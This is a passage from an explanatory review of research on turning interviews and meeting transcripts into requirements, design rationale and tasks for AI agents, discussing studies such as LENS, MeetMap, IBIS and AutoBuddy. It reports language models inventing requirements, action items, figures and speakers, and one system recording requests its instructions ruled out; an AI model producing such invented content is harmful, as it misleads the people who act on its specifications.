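Dente and colleagues then had Qwen models of several sizes write up to 50 stories for each student project, and used Qwen3-32B to score them. Larger models covered more of the interviews, and the models' stories covered more than the students' did. The students wrote 62 stories per project on average, so the number of stories doesn't explain the difference, though Dente and colleagues suggest that models tend to produce more output. They also suggest that models pick up things that people overlook, which may be right. But the models may also have written broader stories, since a vague story can match many segments. A story asking for refunds to be "easy to manage" would match segments throughout an interview with Renske but give an agent almost nothing to act on.

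The students also scored lower on faithfulness than most of the models. Dente and colleagues expected this, because the course allowed students to refine their requirements outside the interviews and use other sources. Like the analysts in the summer-camp experiment, the students had added their own material. Qwen3-32B was both the judge and one of the models compared, which may have raised its scores slightly.

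Dente and colleagues warn that coverage doesn't measure completeness, because a need that nobody mentioned can't lower coverage. They would like a study comparing coverage with requirements that experts confirmed.

A faithful story can also be wrong, as the misunderstanding about the baby swing showed, or out of date because people changed their minds. If Tom had first suggested a limit of €50 and the others had talked him out of it, perhaps ten turns later, a story with the €50 limit would still count as faithful because the segment with his suggestion supports it.

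A judge might well accept "hampers are not refundable" based on Ines's remark, even though the story omits the exception she introduced with "unless". The story would then count as supported and the segment as covered. Looking for each part of the transcript in the specification works only if the parts are smaller than three speaker turns. The judge checks the reason in a user story even less closely, because it is prompted to pay special attention to the goal. It could therefore miss an invented "so that" clause, and an agent needs the correct reason when the rule doesn't quite fit.

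### What practising analysts made of the results

Professionals have rated requirements written by software fairly favorably, even when the model was weak. *RECOVER* (Voria, Casillo and colleagues, 2024) used the smallest version of Llama 2, with seven billion parameters. A simple classifier first selects the turns that seem to contain requirements. The program then drops turns of fewer than seven words and joins each question to the turn that follows it. Llama 2 writes requirements from the remaining text. The test used a 40-minute conversation about a football association's portal. The classifier found 39 of the 51 turns that the researchers considered relevant, and wrongly selected 23 others.

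Twenty requirements engineers with five to ten years' experience rated the requirements without knowing where they came from. For correctness, 72% of the ratings were favourable, compared with 64% for completeness and 66% for whether a developer could act on the requirement. "Complete" meant only that the requirements captured everything in the excerpt, which is a much less demanding standard than a complete specification. When the engineers learned that software had written the requirements, all of them kept their ratings, and 13 of the 20 said they would adopt the tool.

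Because Llama 2 worked through one excerpt at a time, it missed part of a requirement whose details were spread over several turns. Human experts who read the whole conversation concluded that anyone, registered or not, should be able to see and download information about events. Llama 2 wrote three separate requirements about viewing and downloading, none of which mentioned unregistered visitors.

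The study's three experts, who had between 7 and 25 years' experience, produced 104, 36 and 17 requirements from the same conversation. They needed two rounds of structured discussion to agree on 28. The counts differed partly because one expert turned nearly every sentence into a requirement, while the others combined related points. But the experts also disagreed about what the system should do. One wanted the association's administrators to manage the teams' budgets, another gave the teams a budgeting portal, and the third gave access to administrative and managerial staff within the teams. An agent would therefore take instructions about money from different people depending on which list it worked from.

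*Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (Pasquale, Ragone and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 on a real project at Fincons, an IT consulting company, for software that tracks where and when a distributor may show films and other media. The models worked from two slide presentations and a set of meeting minutes, so whoever took the minutes had already decided what to keep. Each model first summarised these documents and then wrote user stories thirty times, and the researchers kept the stories that came up most often.

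All three models missed some of the same stories that the company's analysts had written. Pasquale and colleagues attribute this to tacit knowledge that the analysts had and the documents lacked. That is probably part of the reason, but the method could also lose information in other ways. The prompt for the summaries told the models to leave out dates, locations and countries, even though the software's whole purpose is to track where and when. Keeping the most frequent stories also removes those that a model generated only occasionally. Sharfuddin and Breaux, by contrast, repeated their extraction to catch goals that a single run would miss.

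The analyst who had written the original documents reviewed the drafts. She found them coherent but too general, because they listed features without specifying exactly what to build. She estimated that they would save her 10% to 15% of the drafting time. Pasquale and colleagues point out that she might have been biased against a tool that does part of her job. That's possible, and one person's estimate is weak evidence. But she was the only person in the company who knew the project well enough to judge the documents, and someone who knew less might have been happier with them.

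### Requirements that nobody stated

Voria and colleagues prompted Llama 2 to use only what people had said. In earlier trials, they had also asked for requirements about the system's qualities, and the model often made up ones that nobody had discussed. They acknowledge that the stricter prompt may miss needs that people take for granted.

In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) took the risk of inferring needs that people had not stated. They tested their system, LENS, which uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on twelve interviews at the cybersecurity company eSentire. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered the work of staff who monitor security threats. LENS first extracts the requirements that people stated. It then rereads the interview with a list of the company's software tools and suggests *latent*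 requirements, which are plausible uses of software that nobody asked for. Each suggestion includes a reason and a link to the transcript passage that prompted it.

In one interview, someone wanted to see information about analysts' performance in one place, including the questions that analysts kept asking on the internal messaging system. LENS extracted a stated requirement to collect and sort those questions. It also inferred that the company could automatically generate notes for one-on-one meetings, and could transcribe recorded calls and check their quality, although nobody had asked for either.

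For stated requirements, LENS reached 73% precision and 100% recall at the best of four settings for how much the model's output varies. Precision at the other three was between 41% and 64%. The percentages also rest on very few cases, since they imply that about twelve hours of interviews contained only around 16 stated requirements.

Two thirds of the false positives came from descriptions of manual work. For example, someone said that a review was done by hand and took a long time, and LENS recorded a request to automate it, although its instructions ruled this out. Other errors came from remarks about existing automation. In one, a speaker said that a process was now automated and added "right?" to confirm it, and LENS recorded that the speaker wanted to automate it. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest removing tags like "right?" before the model reads the transcript. This might prevent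 the error, but it would also remove the sign that the speaker was unsure. Zappavigna's argument about what people reveal through grammar is a reason to keep the tags.

LENS inferred 104 latent requirements, more than six for each stated one. Two experts from the company who were not authors of the paper rated how much time each requirement would save compared with doing the task by hand.

| Expected effect on time | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
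|---|---|---|
| Would cost time | 8.7% | 15.4% |
| No gain | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Uncertain | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Moderate gain | 46.2% | 20.2% |
| High gain | 26.9% | 56.7% |

On average, the experts expected 75% of the suggestions to save time. They agreed moderately about which ones (kappa 0.54), though the second expert was much more enthusiastic. They found many of the suggestions new. In about half of their comments, they complained of missing technical detail, and in another 16% they said that the proposed tool couldn't do what LENS required of it.

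These are good results for a source of ideas, which is how Sivakumar and colleagues present LENS. They are much weaker evidence that LENS recovered what the interviewees meant, because the experts judged whether an idea would save time and nobody asked the interviewees whether they wanted it. A team leader might welcome software that checks the quality of every call, but the analysts on those calls might object, and the rating scale could not record their objection. Sivakumar and colleagues say that a better definition of latent requirements should consider ethics, law and whether the people affected would accept them.

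The user story format makes this worse, because a requirement that the language model added, such as "As a team leader, I want to transcribe and analyse call recordings", reads like something a team leader said. An agent that receives it in the same list as the stated requirements can't distinguish it from them.

### Building software from the extracted requirements

None of these studies built anything from the requirements, so they couldn't show whether a missing or invented requirement would have mattered. Two projects from late 2026 come closer. *SWE-Clar* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, to read the initial requests and recorded client–freelancer conversations for 100 software jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The model extracted the requirements critical to delivery, including some it inferred from context. Coding agents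 must build the software from an incomplete request, but can question a simulated client who knows the full requirements. Acceptance tests then check the software.

That test is far more demanding than asking an analyst for a rating. But the simulated client is based only on what GPT-6 Astra got from the conversation, which may not include everything the real client wanted. The tests can show that the software meets an inferred requirement, but not that the client ever had it in mind.

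*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes an agent that turns transcripts of developers working with coding agents into task specifications. Every requirement must come from the developer's instructions or from a coding agent's proposal that the developer explicitly approved. The agent writing the specification reads the complete transcripts, because developers add constraints later and sometimes withdraw a requirement in another session. A separate model checks the draft against the sources, and the project discards the task if the draft still fails after two revisions.

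The rule about approval would also help with interviews. It allows good ideas from the analyst or the model if the principal has agreed to them, and it would exclude a €50 limit that the group had rejected. But the rule is strict, and it would also exclude the fraud. Unlike an agent starting work, the writer can also look at the finished code to see which of the things they discussed the developer and agent completed.

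Strict tracing leaves out what people want but don't say, and inference may add things they don't want. A sensible compromise is to list stated and inferred requirements separately and ask the principal about the inferred ones. Tom could answer "Should the agent stop if several refunds go to the same address?" in a few seconds, but a hundred such questions would take much longer. The experts at eSentire each needed four to five hours to review their 104.

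The model also has to generate the right question. Seven models that interviewed simulated users in *ReqElicitGym* (2026) uncovered less than half of the users' implicit requirements. What a model infers probably depends a lot on the material it receives besides the transcript. LENS, which had a list of software tools, suggested more uses for them. If the shop gave a model its spring refund records, the model might generate a question about the mixers.

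## Design meetings mapped as questions, options and arguments

A list of requirements seldom includes the options a group rejected. In software design, a *design rationale* is a record of the reasons for a decision, including which options people rejected and why. If circumstances change, an agent could use this record to check whether the reason for rejecting an option still holds. Since the mid-1980s, some teams have tried to produce a design rationale during the meeting, by sorting what people say as they say it.

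Much of this work goes back to the *issue-based information system* (IBIS), which Werner Kunz and the design theorist Horst Rittel proposed in 1970. Rittel was interested in what he called *wicked problems*, such as those in social policy. The people concerned can't agree on how to define these problems, solutions are better or worse instead of right or wrong, and there is no clear point at which to stop working on them. Rittel thought people could tackle such problems only by arguing about them, and IBIS is a way to keep track of the argument.

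### How an IBIS map works

An IBIS map has three kinds of entry. An *issue* is a question the group needs to settle, a *position* is a possible answer, and an *argument* is a reason for or against a position. Later versions call them questions, ideas, pros and cons. In 1988 Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman described gIBIS, a program that let a team debate by building the map on screen. It allowed only certain links between entries. Buckingham Shum's *Negotiating the Construction and Reconstruction of Organisational Memories* (1997) includes a diagram of them.

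| From | Permitted links | To |
|---|---|---|
| Position | responds to | Issue |
| Argument | supports, objects to | Position |
| Issue | questions, is suggested by | Position or argument |
| Issue | generalises, specialises, replaces, questions, is suggested by | Another issue |

An argument can't link to another argument, so someone who doubts a reason has to raise a new issue that questions it.

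Suppose the three colleagues at the online shop also discuss when their agent should pay a refund. Tom says it should wait until the goods are back in the warehouse, because otherwise people will keep them. Renske says, for the third time that morning, that customers hate waiting. Ines adds that returned parcels sit unopened for a week in December. Tom says, "Well, I suppose it could pay when the courier scans the parcel." After a pause, Renske says that would do. The map might look like this, with a plus for each supporting argument and a minus for each objection:

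```
ISSUE: When should the agent pay a refund?

  POSITION: When the goods reach the warehouse
    + Otherwise people will keep the goods
    - Customers hate waiting
    - Parcels sit unopened for a week in December

  POSITION: When the courier scans the parcel
```

The map keeps both options and the reasons for and against the first. If Ines later hires people to open parcels on the day they arrive, a reader can see that one objection to Tom's original idea no longer applies. The map also makes gaps easier to notice. The second option has no arguments under it, and someone who tried to add some might realise that a courier will scan an empty box. A map of the original refund meeting would also show Tom's €100 limit with no arguments under it, which might prompt someone to ask the reason for the limit.

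The map leaves out how people spoke. Renske's third complaint about waiting gets one line, the same as a remark made only once. The map also omits Tom's "I suppose", so both positions look equally firm, although he gave way on the second without saying he was satisfied. That information would help an agent that received a suspiciously light parcel. The permitted links can't show which position the group chose, so someone has to mark the decision separately.

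IBIS also has no separate place for the group's goals. Tom's worry about people keeping the goods would apply to many decisions, but the map attaches it to one. Some later schemes address this. One, called Questions, Options and Criteria, lists the standards a group uses to compare its options. The more elaborate Decision Representation Language has entries for goals and lets people dispute whether a claim supports an option. An agent would probably get more from the richer schemes, since it needs goals to handle cases the group didn't discuss. But Buckingham Shum favoured schemes like IBIS for meetings because people can use them quickly.

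### Eleven design flaws at NCR

*Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System* (Yakemovic and Conklin, 1990) describes the best-known trial, at the computer manufacturer NCR. A team developing a large commercial system recorded its issues, positions and arguments in an indented text outline. Converting the outline into a graphical map later revealed eleven design flaws. According to Buckingham Shum, the team estimated that the time saved by finding them was three to six times the cost of the conversion. In 1997 he knew of no other case in which anyone had put a financial value on the benefits of such a record.

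That ratio covers only the conversion and leaves out the largest part of the work, which was writing the outline in the first place. It is also unclear how much IBIS itself helped expose the flaws. Converting the outline meant reviewing old decisions and working out how each item related to the others, and carefully rereading ordinary minutes might have exposed some of the same flaws. The students who listened again to requirements interviews found plenty of new questions without drawing a map.

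The method didn't spread easily to other teams. Buckingham Shum attributes much of its success at NCR to the team's enthusiasm, particularly that of the person who maintained the record, and says different working practices and cultures held the method back elsewhere.

Conklin later developed *dialogue mapping*, in which a trained facilitator draws the map in front of the group as it talks. This spares participants most of the clerical work and lets them ask for corrections before the meeting ends. A *scribe* can instead make the map privately, for the team to review afterwards or consult only if needed. This interferes less with the discussion, but a mistake may never be corrected if no one checks the map.

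### What it costs to sort the talk

In a 1994 review, Buckingham Shum and Nick Hammond asked whether records of this kind were useful enough to justify the effort. Buckingham Shum's 1997 paper explains that a team that films every meeting and stores every document does little work at first, but someone has to find the relevant part later. Sorting ideas during the meeting moves the work to a time when people are also trying to think.

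He divides that work into four tasks, all of which come up in the exchange about refunds. Tom's first remark contains a position and an argument, so the mapper has to separate them (*unbundling*). This can help the discussion, because people often take disagreement with one part of a remark as a rejection of the whole. The mapper then decides what each part is (*classification*). If Renske had asked, "Can't we just pay them straight away?", that would have been a position phrased as a question. Each entry also needs a short label (*naming*), which depends on who will read it. A colleague who was there may understand "December problem", but an agent wouldn't. Finally, the mapper decides where the entry belongs (*structuring*), including whether a new question repeats an old one in different words.

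Buckingham Shum cites evidence that this discipline can focus a meeting about a wicked problem, but also that it can slow a group down for no benefit when the problem is simpler. The refund limit is probably closer to a simple problem. Three people who already agree don't need to build a map to find that out, even though the agent could benefit from knowing their reasons.

Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall made a broader objection in *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), arguing that software often requires people to categorize their thoughts before they know what those thoughts are. People may not yet know how an idea relates to the others, or may be unable to express what they know in the system's terms. They also hesitate to commit to a structure that could turn out to be wrong. Some leave the idea out, and others put it in the closest category.

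Ines's unfinished remark about hampers shows how this could happen. "Unless they turn up, you know" is hardly a position or an argument. If she had to choose a label before speaking, she might finish the thought and say "spoiled", which would help everyone, or she might decide the remark wasn't worth the trouble. Shipman and Marshall recommended that people enter material informally and add structure gradually, with software suggesting some of it.

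People may have other reasons to withhold things. Buckingham Shum reports that Conklin and Jonathan Grudin both suggested employees might refuse to document who made a decision and why, for fear of blame if it went wrong. Powerful people may also dislike seeing their arguments displayed on an equal footing with everyone else's. Having somebody else draw the map wouldn't prevent either reaction, because neither depends on how hard the map is to draw.

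People who took part in a discussion can fill in the gaps in a terse map from memory, but Buckingham Shum cites two studies in which outsiders had trouble understanding maps of discussions they had missed. An agent given the map is also an outsider, unless it has the recording too. Buckingham Shum recommends linking each entry to the relevant documents, or having a team member record a guided tour of the map. But he warns that the added context may itself need explaining, and that busy people are less likely to read it if it is long. Length should matter less to a language model, though it would still have to work out which parts were important.

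### Letting a language model draw the map

If sorting the talk is the main obstacle, a language model could do the sorting that Conklin's facilitator did. *MeetMap* (Chen, Yap and colleagues, 2025) tested this in video meetings. The program transcribes each speaker's turn and sends it to OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, which writes one or more short summaries and labels each as a question, idea, pro or con. When someone talks for long, the program starts a new turn at the first sentence ending after 50 words, so that the others don't have to wait for the summaries. These appear in a side panel, coloured by speaker, and double-clicking one opens the original words.

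Chen and colleagues compared two designs. In Human-Map, participants drag the summaries onto a shared canvas and draw the links themselves. In AI-Map, GPT-4 also detects when the topic has changed, then arranges the previous topic's summaries into a small map that people can edit. An earlier version built one large map of the whole conversation, which some people found overwhelming.

Chen and colleagues recruited 20 people through University of Michigan mailing lists and put them in ten pairs of strangers. Each pair used both designs and a more ordinary setup with a Zoom call, a shared Google Doc and a live Otter.ai transcript with a new summary about every three minutes. The topics were attendance checks in classes, smart devices in university buildings and mental health services on campus. Each partner received a different point of view, and the two had to reach a decision together. They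 had two seven-minute discussions on each topic, with a three-minute break after each discussion. Their data came from surveys, interviews, recordings and logs of what people did on screen.

| Measure | Human-Map compared with ordinary tools | AI-Map compared with ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected how the pair made its decision | Better (p = 0.001) | Better (p = 0.003) |
| Summarised the discussion accurately | Better (p = 0.03) | Better (p = 0.002) |
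| Helped the pair reach a consensus | Better (p = 0.003) | Better (p = 0.004) |
| Helped people keep up | Better (p = 0.017) | Reported as better, but with an impossible figure |

These are the participants' own ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tools were equally good. The reported "p = 0.46 < 0.05" is impossible because 0.46 is greater than 0.05, and the 0.46 may be a misprint for 0.046.

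People did more work on their shared notes with MeetMap, particularly in Human-Map, but didn't report a higher workload. This supports the claim that a model can take over much of the sorting. Some of the extra activity comes from the design, though, because people have to move things around to make a map in Human-Map. People also took very few notes with the ordinary tools, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a built-in shared editor might have made a fairer comparison.

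It is hard to tell how much the questions, ideas, pros and cons contributed to MeetMap's good ratings, because its summaries were also shorter than Otter's and appeared much sooner. Of the 20 participants, 14 were confused by the wait for Otter's summaries, and all 20 thought the full transcript was too much to read. A plain list of short, immediate summaries might have earned many of the same good ratings, but the study didn't include one.

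### What people did when they could see the map

The interviews and recordings give better clues about whether the structure changed the discussion. In one session, GPT-4 labelled a point as a con, and a participant who had thought of it as a benefit suggested that the partners might have misunderstood each other. Like an analyst's confusion in a requirements interview, the wrong label gave someone a reason to ask for clarification. Three participants found it less confrontational to correct the software's summary than to correct their partner directly.

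The categories also prompted some people to look for what was missing. One participant said that if an idea had three pros and one con, they would ask the team whether there were more cons. Seven of the 20 thought the categories encouraged reflection or consideration of other points of view. In three of the ten pairs, participants using Human-Map created entries to guide what they would discuss next. Such prompting could make a specification more complete, since people would state reasons they might otherwise have left unsaid. It could also produce reasons that played no part in the decision, like the explanations Nisbett and Wilson distrusted.

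Nobody checked whether people withheld anything. Three participants said the four categories didn't always fit and asked for others, so the restriction remained even though the model did the labelling. The colour-coding might also worry people who fear blame, because it shows who said what. Some participants liked it because it helped them find their own contributions, but they were strangers discussing campus policy and had no manager who might read the map later. Workplace meetings with AI notetakers are a better test of the fear of blame.

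For someone who wants instructions for an agent, the difference between the two designs may matter more than how they compare with Zoom. Most participants said they understood the session better and could recall it more easily after building the map themselves. Five found the discussion harder to recall with AI-Map, and one said the AI "adds another logic to explain the conversation". Only two people pointed out inaccurate summaries with AI-Map, and others were relaxed about wrong links. One participant didn't mind some errors because checking took so little effort. Six said building the map themselves made them more critical, because they felt responsible for the result.

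AI-Map's users opened the original transcript more often than Human-Map's users did, so they weren't simply careless. But a wrong link could do much more harm in a specification than in a reminder of a meeting. If GPT-4 had put Renske's complaint about waiting under the wrong position, the agent would have had a reason to delay refunds. Asking the three colleagues to link the reasons to the decision themselves would take a few minutes and might catch such an error.

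Chen and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the summaries or maps. A model from late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, which might help but could also make people check even less. They also didn't give a map to a person or agent who had missed the discussion, so the study doesn't show whether outsiders would have the same difficulty with these maps as they had with earlier ones.

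### Asking people what the meeting is for

MeetMap displayed the agenda, but an agenda item such as "refunds" doesn't show what the group wants to achieve. In *Are We On Track?*, Chen, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2025) studied two software prototypes designed to bring up the group's goals during a meeting. The participants were 15 employees of a global technology company, 11 of whom worked in research. Each supplied a recording and transcript of a real meeting, then tried both prototypes on it while the researchers interviewed them.

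The passive prototype used a language model to infer the meeting's goals and topics from the transcript. It displayed them in a sidebar, with coloured bands connecting each topic to the goals it served. If no clear goal had emerged in the first five minutes, the active prototype interrupted with a question such as "What does success look like for this meeting?" It also interrupted with a question if the discussion seemed to have drifted from the inferred goal. Participants could vote to discuss the question, agree with it but carry on, or reply that they were on track. If a majority wanted to discuss it, the software summarised the discussion.

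The employees saw a clear goal as the basis for everything else, because they couldn't judge whether a discussion had gone off track without knowing its purpose. They thought the sidebar would help them stay focused without getting in the way. The questions were better at making people stop and act, but risked disrupting the conversation. Dialogue mapping has a similar trade-off, since a map that everyone works on can shape the discussion in a way that a scribe's private notes can't.

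These are opinions about meetings that had already finished, so they can't show whether colleagues would have answered the question, ignored it or resented it, or whether anyone would have changed course after looking at the sidebar. Goguen and Linde's warning about asking people to describe what they would do applies here, although replaying a real meeting gives people more to go on than a hypothetical one. The MeetMap pairs worked with the display while they talked, so that study is stronger evidence that a visible structure can affect a discussion.

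Asking about success could be very useful for delegation, because the answer may supply the goal that an IBIS map lacks. Displaying a goal that the software has inferred is riskier. If the sidebar at the shop showed "reduce refund costs", Renske would probably object, and the three might then work out what they really wanted. But if she was busy talking and nobody else minded, they could spend the rest of the meeting on costs, and the transcript would then support a goal that came from the software.

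## Meeting transcripts searched for decisions and tasks, and agents that act on them

In most teams, somebody goes through the notes or recording after a meeting to find out what the group decided and who has to do what, rather than drawing a map during the discussion. Language models now do much of this work, and an agent can also carry out the tasks it finds.

Decisions are hard to find because people seldom announce them. In the discussion about when to pay a refund, Tom said, "Well, I suppose it could pay when the courier scans the parcel," and Renske said that would do. Suppose Ines then says, "So, on the scan," and Tom murmurs "mm". Twenty minutes later, during a discussion of staff holidays, Ines points out that a courier will scan even an empty box. "Not for the mixers, then," says Tom, and nobody objects. Reconstructing the decision takes all six remarks, from three people. A program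 that picked only the clearest remark would choose "So, on the scan" and miss the exception for mixers.

### Splitting a decision into parts

Much of the research on this problem uses the AMI corpus, a collection of recorded and transcribed meetings. In the scenario meetings, four people play a project manager, an industrial designer, a user-interface specialist and a marketing expert designing a remote control (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026, *Speak for Me*). Kirstein, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *You need to MIMIC to get FAME*, count 137 meetings with an average of 514 turns and about 4,900 words. Their summaries average about 110 words, or one word for every 45 spoken.

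Fernández, Frampton and colleagues (2008), in *Modelling and Detecting Decisions in Multi-party Dialogue*, labelled utterances by the part they play in reaching a decision.

| Role | What the speaker does | In the refund discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Raises the matter to settle | Renske says that customers hate waiting |
| Proposal | Suggests an answer | "I suppose it could pay when the courier scans the parcel" |
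| Restatement | Repeats or sums up the answer | "So, on the scan" |
| Agreement | Accepts it | Renske says that would do, and Tom says "mm" |

The roles help because they put weak evidence in context. "Mm" can mean almost anything, but after a restatement it probably means yes. Fernández and colleagues found that this approach did better than earlier systems, which only marked utterances as related to a decision or not. *Real-time decision detection in multi-party dialogue* (Frampton, Huang and colleagues, 2009) adapted it to run during the meeting. *Learning About Meetings* (Kim and Rudin, 2013) gives tentative evidence that the persuasive words in a proposal often predict whether the group will accept it.

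An agent needs the content of a decision as well as its location in the transcript. *Meeting Decision Tracker* (2022) describes a program that finds the relevant utterances and then rewrites them with the missing context, because they usually make no sense alone. For example, "That would do" might become "The agent should pay the refund when the courier scans the parcel." The rewriting makes the decision usable, but it is likely to drop Tom's "I suppose", as the issue map did.

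AMI is less useful for studying tacit knowledge because its participants were playing roles and share little history. Privacy and cost make recordings of real meetings scarce, so Kirstein and colleagues generated 800 artificial ones in which simulated participants discuss Wikipedia articles. Human raters gave the English meetings a median of 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness, the same as AMI. Such meetings may be good enough for testing summaries, but they are a poor test of whether software notices what colleagues leave unsaid, because the simulated participants have little shared background to leave out.

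### What language models still get wrong

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for mistakes that meeting assistants still make. One model planned which kinds of question to ask, and another wrote questions that a participant might have. The assistant answered them from the transcript. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whether the transcript supported it and whether it was complete, and any score of 3 or below counted as a failure. The planner used the scores to direct more questions at the assistant's weak points. The test covered 20 transcripts, six of them from AMI.

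| Type of meeting | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product design (AMI) | 7.0% | 14.5% | 20.2% |
| Academic research | 5.8% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| Parliamentary | 3.4% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| All 20 transcripts | 5.2% | 10.1% | 15.3% |

These failure rates are for questions that the planner selected to be difficult. In a comparison on five transcripts, choosing the kinds of question at random reduced the failure rate from 7.1% to 2.9%. So a model that is about a year old answers most questions about a meeting correctly. The design meetings, where people talk informally and change topic quickly, caused about twice as many failures as the parliamentary sessions.

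The most common error, at 27% of failures, was an overconfident paraphrase, such as "Tom decided that the agent should pay on the scan." Another 17% of failures gave numbers or amounts that the transcript didn't justify, and 16% named the wrong speaker. Weaker models got the speaker wrong more often, while GPT-5.2-chat's characteristic failure was inventing action items. Some of the failed answers were accurate but left out something important. When the judge scored only accuracy, the failure rate on the five transcripts fell from 7.1% to 5.2%.

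The judge was itself a GPT-5.2 model. A Claude model's ratings confirmed 85% of the failures the judge flagged in a check, but two thirds of the answers in that check were deliberately weak or corrupted. Real problems were much rarer in the main test, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the flagged failures there. The differences between models and between types of meeting are probably more reliable than the failure rates themselves.

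In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (2025), Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues gave seven users recaps of work meetings they had attended. One view listed highlights, and another organised the discussion into structured minutes. The users found both useful, in different situations. But the recaps could miss important details and didn't reflect what mattered to a particular person, and crediting a remark to the wrong colleague could harm relations in the group. The study was too small to show how common these problems are.

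Mistakes about who spoke can start before a language model receives the transcript. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes how transcription software may join one person's short remark to someone else's longer one. This is especially likely with murmured agreement. If the software attached Renske's "that would do" to Tom's turn, Tom would appear to agree with himself. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that a language model can compensate for some errors in transcription and speaker labels when it writes a summary.

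It is also hard to tell whom a speaker is addressing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people on AMI meetings. The models were better at predicting who would speak next, but people were better at identifying the addressee, even when a model had the audio and video. If Ines says, "Could you sort that out by Friday?", the transcript contains a task and a deadline, but the agent may give the task to the wrong person.

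Corrections cause further trouble. In one task in *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives seventeen lines of meeting notes and must create five tasks with the right owners, due dates and dependencies, and change the date of an existing task. In one version, the agent also receives a notice that a deadline is in ten days, not two weeks. Zhu and colleagues tested fifteen open-weight models on this and 23 other kinds of task, with and without such a correction. With the correction, 52 successes became failures and 20 failures became successes. Each model attempted each version only once, so chance explains some of these changes, but the imbalance suggests that corrections make tasks harder. These corrections were also explicit, which makes them much easier to recognise than a remark like "Not for the mixers, then."

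People can catch some of these errors if they review what the software proposes. Researchers at the University of Washington use a system called Aleena to turn transcripts of meetings and chats into lists of issues, risks and open questions, and sometimes into draft code changes. A person then accepts, edits or rejects each one. *Aleena* (Dani, Garcia Jurado Suarez and colleagues, 2026) reports no results yet, but the researchers plan to count how many proposals people keep, edit or close without acting on them. Those counts would be useful evidence, though people can easily approve a plausible item without checking it.

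### Remembering who said what

An assistant that works with a team for months needs to store past conversations and find the relevant parts later. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested several such memory systems on group chats that GPT-5 wrote for simulated colleagues with different roles, styles and vocabularies. The colleagues often disagreed and occasionally reversed a decision. The correct answers to some test questions depended on who was asking, because a word like "token" can mean a piece of text to one colleague and a login credential to another.

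The best system overall, Hindsight, answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. Questions about facts or decisions that had changed were harder. HippoRAG did best on these, with 27.1% correct, while Hindsight got 17.8% and Mem0 got 4.7%. Yang and colleagues explain that Mem0 adds new statements alongside old ones without working out whose view has changed. If Tom first suggested €50 and later agreed to €100, such a system could return either figure.

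Ordinary keyword search through the original messages answered 43.2% of the questions, beating four of the five agent memory systems. Those systems extract facts or write notes as messages arrive, and apparently lose information needed to answer the questions. Wrong answers usually occurred because the system hadn't found the right message. This is a good reason to keep the transcript even after a model has extracted the decisions.

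The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a simpler retrieval system had failed to answer. An assistant would do better on ordinary questions. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, did the extraction, so a newer model might lose less information. However, typed messages come with the author's name attached, which makes them easier to work with than a recording of people talking over each other.

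### Finding and completing 120 office tasks

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find work that someone needs to do and then complete it. Its benchmark, AutoBuddy-Bench (November 2026), simulates six months at an organisation. Nobody tells the agent what to do, so it has to work out which requests an employee still needs to deal with from that employee's mail, chat, calendar, files and business records on a particular day.

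The 120 tasks cover 44 employees. Fifty-four tasks require a document or a message about a report, a client or work shared between teams. Forty-nine require changes in business systems, such as closing support tickets or sending the invoices that a rule selects. The other 17 are about research experiments and staff numbers.

The program that creates the organisation also calculates the correct outcome of each task from the organisation's records and rules. In one example, an employee must choose which of three trained AI models to promote. The model from Run B has the best result, but that run used more training data, and the lab's rule allows comparisons only between runs that used the same data. The correct choice is therefore the model from Run A. The agent can see the records and the rule, but not the answer.

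Chen and colleagues built an agent, AutoBuddy, that works in three stages.

1. **Profile.** It reads recent records to learn the employee's role and projects.
2. **Discovery.** It searches the mail, chat, calendar and files, and lists the tasks it finds with the evidence for each.
3. **Execution.** For each listed task that matches one of the 120, it starts a new session in which it can send messages and change files and records. It begins with its own description of the task and can reread the sources.

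A task counts as found if the agent cites the original request. The execution score depends on what changed in the simulated office, not on what the agent reports about its own work. The end-to-end score is the average execution score over all gradable tasks, with missed tasks scored as zero. Chen and colleagues ran AutoBuddy three times with each of 17 language models. The table shows six of them, including the best and the worst.

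| Model | Tasks found | Execution score on tasks found | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1% | 0.582 | 0.470 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82.8% | 0.392 | 0.325 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.3% | 0.471 | 0.234 |

Weak models lost credit mainly by failing to find tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed about 60 of the 120 tasks in each run, which accounted for 65% of the credit it lost. Most mid-ranked models found the majority of tasks but often stopped before making the required change. The five strongest missed only three to nine tasks per run, so most of the credit they lost was on tasks they had found. They had the most trouble with business systems, because the agent must change the right records and no others.

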